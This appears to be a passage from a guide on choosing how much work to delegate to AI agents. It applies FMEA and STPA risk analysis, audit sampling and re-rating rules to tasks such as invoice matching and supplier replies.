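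The guidance also includes a case study from Dayos, a company that uses an agent to handle its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles the safest 60 percent, such as password resets, without an engineer. An engineer approves its proposed fix for another 30 percent, and the agent doesn't work on the remaining 10 percent, which include changes to permissions. Someone still audits a sample of the safest requests every two weeks.

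*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) uses a table to set the delegation level from four judgements: how structured the task is, how easily someone can verify the result, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has already done that kind of task. The resulting levels are close to those in the worked example. A person would review every change of bank details and every payment run, and the AI would not work on an important estimate that nobody can verify. For invoice matching, a person would review everything until the AI had a long record of good work, then audit a sample.

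Bara suggests starting with a 20 percent sample. For matching, that would cost $1,200 a month instead of $300, and sampled audit would still be much cheaper than approval. The table is quicker to use than a cost comparison, but it doesn't account for how many mistakes people make. Bara has not yet tested it in the field and describes its thresholds as reasoned estimates.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, memory and access to data. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, so good scores elsewhere can't offset it. The first step of the procedure has the same purpose. Liu and colleagues say that the average score helps to separate low risk from medium, but under their rules it never changes the result, because an agent without a 3 is low-risk if all its scores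 are 1 and medium-risk otherwise. The tier determines which safeguards the agent needs. Since most agents with access to payments would be high-risk, the tiers are less useful for choosing between approval and drafting.

Sometimes the best choice is a set of fixed rules rather than an agent or a person. *Identifying tasks to delegate*, a training course from the software company SAP, sorts tasks by the seriousness of errors and the need for consistent results, and recommends fixed rules when both are high. Adding up the month-end totals is one such task, and a spreadsheet can do it.

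Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, studied which tasks people want to delegate to AI. They collected 992 usable survey answers about 100 tasks, from diagnosing cancer to cleaning the house. Participants chose between no AI, a person leading with help from AI, AI leading with help from a person, and full automation. They most often chose a person leading with help from AI, and the average answer did not favour full automation for any task.

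Trust in the machine's ability correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate, at 0.52 when participants imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined an expert doing it. None of the three measures of risk correlated with it to a statistically significant degree after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests. The survey predates today's agents, and each task had only four or five respondents, who often disagreed. Still, it suggests that employees asked which tasks to delegate might base their answers more on how much they trust the agent than on how much harm it could do.

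Lubars and Tan also asked about motivation, which an analysis of failures does not cover. Participants were less willing to delegate reading bedtime stories to their children than scheduling an important meeting, although they considered the meeting riskier. A clerk might similarly enjoy talking to suppliers and hate matching invoices. For answering suppliers, approval costs only $110 a month more than sampled audit, so the company could reasonably choose between them based on the clerk's preference.

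## Judging the analysis and redoing it

Two competent teams that analyse the same task should reach similar conclusions. When researchers tested this in hospitals, the teams agreed fairly well about how the work was done but much less about how it could fail. Ratings of an agent also go out of date quickly, so a company has to judge both whether the analysis was good and whether it still applies.

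### Two teams, one process

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, followed up an experiment they had begun in 2009. Two teams from large teaching hospitals in the same English health service trust had separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, summarises the results:

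| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | About 50 | About 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Sum of all RPNs | 1,165 | 4,518 | |

The teams disagreed about which five failures were most important. The average RPN was about 23 for one team and 90 for the other, so a company with a fixed threshold could have reached opposite decisions depending on which team it asked.

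The small overlap also suggests that both teams missed many failures. Together they listed about 83 different ones. The calculation used earlier for two overlapping audits gives a total of 50 × 50 ÷ 17, or about 147, which would leave about 64 that neither team listed. This estimate is rough, because the true total would be higher if some failures are easier to think of than others, and lower if the teams sometimes described the same failure in different words.

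Shebl and colleagues then compared the analyses with what happened on the wards. A researcher followed pharmacists for two weeks and watched nurses prepare and give the drugs. The main steps matched those the teams had mapped.

The lists of failures did less well against the trust's incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents over three years, 13 were of a type the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. An omission is easy to overlook because nothing happens. In accounts payable, the equivalent is an invoice the agent never opens.

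The teams also expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. It isn't clear who was right, because staff don't report most errors. Shebl and colleagues cite a study in which voluntary reports picked up only 1 percent of prescribing errors. At that rate, 22 reports in three years would mean about 60 errors a month.

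Some disagreement between teams reflects real differences in how they work. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis* compared two hospitals that used the same radiotherapy technique on the same equipment. Only six failures appeared in both hospitals' top 20, mainly because of differences in day-to-day operation, according to the study. A company therefore shouldn't copy another company's ratings, even if both use the same agent.

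The hospital teams were analysing familiar work. A team that has used an agent for only a month will probably be worse than they were at guessing what can go wrong and how often. It can run trials to measure how often failures happen instead of guessing, but only for failures that somebody has thought to look for.

### The cost of an analysis

Many proposed analyses are never carried out. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) describes introducing the method in a Finnish children's hospital department. Staff proposed 19 topics and completed analyses of eight. Lack of time prevented seven others, and one unit was interested but found no suitable process. In the remaining three cases, the person responsible considered the analysis unnecessary.

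The person in charge of the unit or process always decided whether an analysis was needed. In a company, that person could be the manager who wants to delegate the task, so someone else should decide.

For each completed analysis, a team of three to six people met for two to four hours in total, which works out at about 13 hours of staff time. Westgard quotes an estimate of 96 hours for a typical hospital FMEA. The Finnish teams planned 52 corrective actions, but Färlin-Helin and colleagues don't report whether those actions prevented any harm, so the study can't show whether 13 hours is enough.

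At $30 an hour, a 96-hour analysis costs $2,880. The company in the worked example could save only $2,160 a year by delegating changes to bank details, even if the agent did all the work for free. For a small, dangerous task, it can be cheaper to skip the analysis and leave the work with a person.

For other tasks, the team can save time by rating fewer failures. Shebl and colleagues see the main benefit in bringing different professions together to discuss the work, and argue that not every potential failure needs a numerical rating. An accounts-payable team could list every failure it can think of but rate only those that might change the delegation level.

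### Scoring separately, then talking

The way a team agrees on its scores can change the result. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, had a team score 30 possible failures in chemotherapy twice, once by averaging individual scores and once by discussion. Almost three-fifths of the failures got different scores, and discussion put nearly twice as many above the cutoff for action. Ashley and Armitage lean towards discussion because people have to explain their scores, but discussion can favour whoever is most senior or talks the most. Nobody knew the correct scores, so the comparison can't show which method was more accurate.

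Averaging RPNs can hide a high score given by the one person who knows about a problem. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, a study of a cancer treatment, individual RPNs ranged from 1 to 320, but the highest average was 207.

A team can get the benefits of both methods if each person first writes down a rating and a reason separately, and the team then discusses the largest differences. Suppose three people rate detection for a wrong invoice amount at 3, 4 and 9. The third may know that delivery records often arrive two days late, so the automatic check has nothing to compare the invoice with. The average of about 5 would be wrong either way, because the rating should be close to 9 if that person is right and around 3 or 4 if not.

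The worksheet should keep the lowest and highest scores next to the agreed one. In *A technology-specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists scored independently and then worked with the team to settle their differences, but nobody formally recorded those differences. A reader can't tell how far apart the original scores were.

The team can then work out the delegation level using the lowest and highest ratings in the range. If both give the same level, the team doesn't need to keep debating the rating. If they don't, the team should collect data or choose the more cautious level.

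Two other precautions follow from the hospital results. Two small groups can list failures separately before merging their lists, since each will probably find some that the other missed. The team should also read the past year's complaints, corrections and late-payment notices. Even a short search of such records might have shown the hospital teams that they had left omitted doses off their lists.

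### When ratings expire

Shebl and colleagues warn that the conclusions of an FMEA are usually "short lived" in healthcare because guidelines, technology and staff keep changing. An agent can change even faster. Shefa and Topcu point out that a safety analysis is accurate only for the version of the design that the engineers examined.

Not every change requires a completely new analysis. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each kind.

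| Change | What to redo first |
|---|---|
| New model version | Likelihood and detection for every task, including joint failures and false reports |
| New prompt | Likelihood for the tasks it covers |
| New tool | List of failures, then severity |
| New permission | Severity, then which delegation levels are still allowed |
| New data source | Whether outsiders can write in it, then likelihood |
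| New reviewer or heavier workload | Detection |

Until the team has retested a new model version, the company should either keep using the old one or move the agent to a lower delegation level.

To notice unannounced changes to a rented model, the company can rerun the same 100 old invoices every week. If a change made the agent fail on 4 percent of the invoices it used to read correctly, there would be a 98 percent chance of at least one new error among the 100. The ratings should also expire, perhaps after six months, in case the team misses a gradual change.

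Some agents change themselves, for example by saving lessons from past work and using them later. Pan and colleagues recommend giving each update a version number, testing it independently and having a person confirm any important change. This would be impractical for an agent that saves something every day. The company could instead clear the agent's memory regularly or let it save only certain kinds of information, such as a supplier's preferred language.

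### Reporting failures and checking the repairs

Reliability engineers use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Staff report each failure, someone finds the cause, and the company makes a change to prevent a repeat. The company then checks whether the failure has become less common. For an agent, the change might be a new prompt, a narrower permission or an extra check.

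The log needs enough detail to reconstruct what happened. Pan and colleagues would include the task, the version of everything involved, the information the agent retrieved, the tools it used and any changes to its memory. The log should also show which permissions the software checked, when people stepped in, what changed outside the system and how anyone corrected it. Someone then adds the severity of the failure and the repair.

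The log must also cover successful tasks so that the team can calculate failure rates. It should include near misses too, such as a wrong payment that the bank happened to reject.

A company can easily give a repair too much credit. Suppose the agent made six errors in the 2,000 invoices before a new prompt and three in the 2,000 after it. Even if the prompt had no effect, the chance of a split at least that favourable would be about one in four. The company should keep the prompt if it does no harm, but shouldn't lower the likelihood rating yet.

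### Three months of replies

In the worked example, the company began by having a clerk approve every reply to suppliers, because the trial couldn't rule out a failure rate above about 5.8 percent. Above that rate, approving every reply costs less than auditing a sample.

Suppose the agent then writes 1,200 replies in three months. Automatic checks stop nine wrong ones, and the clerk rejects or corrects another 18. The clerk also misses some errors, so the team has to estimate the total. If tests with planted errors show that the clerk catches two-thirds of them, about 27 wrong replies reached the clerk (18 ÷ 2/3). Adding the nine stopped earlier gives about 36 failures, or 3 percent of all replies.

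| | Trial | Three months of use |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 1,200 |
| Estimated failures | 4 | 36 |
| Estimated failure rate | 4% | 3% |
| Highest plausible rate | 9% | 4.1% |
| Likelihood (O) | 9 | 8 |
| RPN | 216 | 192 |
| Action priority | Medium | Medium |
| Cheaper level at the highest plausible rate | Approval | Sampled audit |

The likelihood rating falls by only one point and the action priority stays the same, but the sampled audit becomes the cheaper delegation level. At a failure rate of 3 percent, switching to it would save the company about $170 a month.

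The result doesn't depend much on the estimate of the clerk's accuracy. If the clerk caught only half of the errors, the highest plausible error rate would be about 5.2 percent, but approval would also prevent less harm, so a sampled audit would still be cheaper. The result depends more on whether the agent stayed the same. If the model had changed after the second month, only the last 400 replies would count.

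### Raising and lowering the delegation level

A company should lower the delegation level quickly but raise it slowly, one level at a time. Before each increase, the team should check that the higher level is cheaper even at the highest plausible failure rate, that the data come from the current version, and that someone has recently tested the controls. Good results on reversible tasks are not enough to justify removing the approval step for irreversible actions. Pan and colleagues advise keeping that step until the controls have been shown to work in real use.

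The rules for lowering the level should be set before anything goes wrong, so that nobody writes them to excuse a failure. One severe failure that escapes the controls should be enough to lower the level, and so should finding that an important control has stopped working, even if no harm has resulted so far.

For minor failures, the company can set a limit on the number of errors. Suppose the clerk now audits 50 replies a month, and every reply needs approval again if three or more of those audited need correction. If the failure rate stays at 3 percent, this rule will cause a false alarm about one month in 25. If the rate rises to 8 percent, the audit has about a one-in-three chance of reaching the limit in any month, so it would take three months on average to react.

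That is acceptable here because, at an 8 percent failure rate, a sampled audit costs only $130 a month more than approval. It would be far too slow for preventing payments to the wrong account, which requires a control before every payment.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

FMEA starts with a part or step that fails, but some accidents happen when everything does what it should. Suppose a manager approves a payment list at 4:00. A clerk enters a supplier's new bank account at 4:05, and at 4:10 the software sends the approved list, which still has the old account. The money goes to the wrong account even though the manager, the clerk and the software all followed their instructions.

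System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a way to look for problems of this kind. The team first lists the losses it wants to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. Then it draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the work and what information comes back. For each instruction in the diagram, the team asks whether harm could result from giving it, not giving it, giving it at the wrong time, or stopping it too soon or too late. Finally, it works out how each unsafe instruction could arise and writes a rule to prevent it. In this case, the software would have to check for changed accounts just before sending the list.

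*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to a calendar agent. In the example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleagues involved, revealing the private appointment in the email. Reading the calendar and sending email are each harmless, but together they leak medical information.

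Doshi and colleagues derive rules from this for software outside the agent to enforce. The software blocks some combinations of actions, requires others, allows safe ones without asking, and has the user confirm doubtful ones. They tested the rules in a mathematical model, where leaks occurred only without the rules. The model covered only sequences up to a certain length, and they had not yet built the software for a working agent. The method also relies on correct labels for private information.

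In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image system. They looked at how engineers prepare the training data, how the image model fits with other models in a product, and how a filmmaker might use it. FMEA produced 47 failure modes and STPA 47 unsafe instructions. With both methods, they found that a filter for foreign words could remove new English words, including those used mainly by particular social groups.

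STPA also found problems between teams. The team responsible for ethics might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them, and the product team might never see what the final image filter blocked. The same person led all six analyses, which took 10 to 12 hours each, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to another. Rismani and colleagues call the work a proof of concept.

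*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared the methods more directly. Three groups of seven students each used STPA, FMEA and a third method on train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. On average, STPA found 44 percent of the safety requirements that any method found and took 116 minutes, while FMEA found 33 percent and took 94 minutes. STPA therefore found about a third more requirements in about a quarter more time. The students had little experience of safety analysis, and there were only nine group sessions.

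Other comparisons are mixed. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, 2018) found that STPA with a security extension could take longer than a version of FMEA that includes attackers, but could also help find more hazards. Sulaman reports that FMEA and STPA gave similar results for a car's collision avoidance system. The extended version of STPA in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) found more hazards than ordinary STPA but was more complicated and took longer.

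FMEA is probably enough for one agent doing a simple task with few tools. If the work passes between several agents, tools or departments, it makes sense to start with STPA, because changing how the parts work together is usually harder than changing one part. Rismani and colleagues suggest that people with a view of the whole system do the STPA and people who know each process do the FMEA.

STPA can't replace FMEA in choosing a delegation level by cost, because STPA doesn't estimate how often anything happens. A company could use STPA to decide which of an agent's actions software must always block, then use FMEA and trial data to compare the remaining levels.

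### Signs of a sound analysis

A manager who has already decided to use an agent may want a worksheet that supports the decision. Shebl and colleagues warn that teams can end up working to lower their RPNs instead of making patients safer. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) also applies STPA to language-model tools that help write such analyses, and identifies hazards such as missing records of what the model did and reports issued with unresolved errors.

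A reviewer can look for these signs that the team did the work properly:

- The team finished the analysis before the decision, and the analysis changed something, such as a permission or a delegation level.
- People who do the job now took part, and someone other than the manager proposing the agent approved the result.
- The list includes work the agent might never do, and failures taken from real complaints and corrections.
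- The worksheet shows individual scores and reasons as well as the agreed ratings.
- Each likelihood rating has a number of failures and a number of tasks behind it, or the row says "not rated".
- Each detection rating comes from a test of the control, including whether it acted in time.
- Ratings don't cluster just below a threshold, and none fell without new evidence or a change to the work.
- The model, prompt, tools, permissions and data sources on the worksheet match those in use today.
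- If a language model helped, the record shows which version it was and what people corrected.
- The team can name a result that would have made it leave the task with a person.
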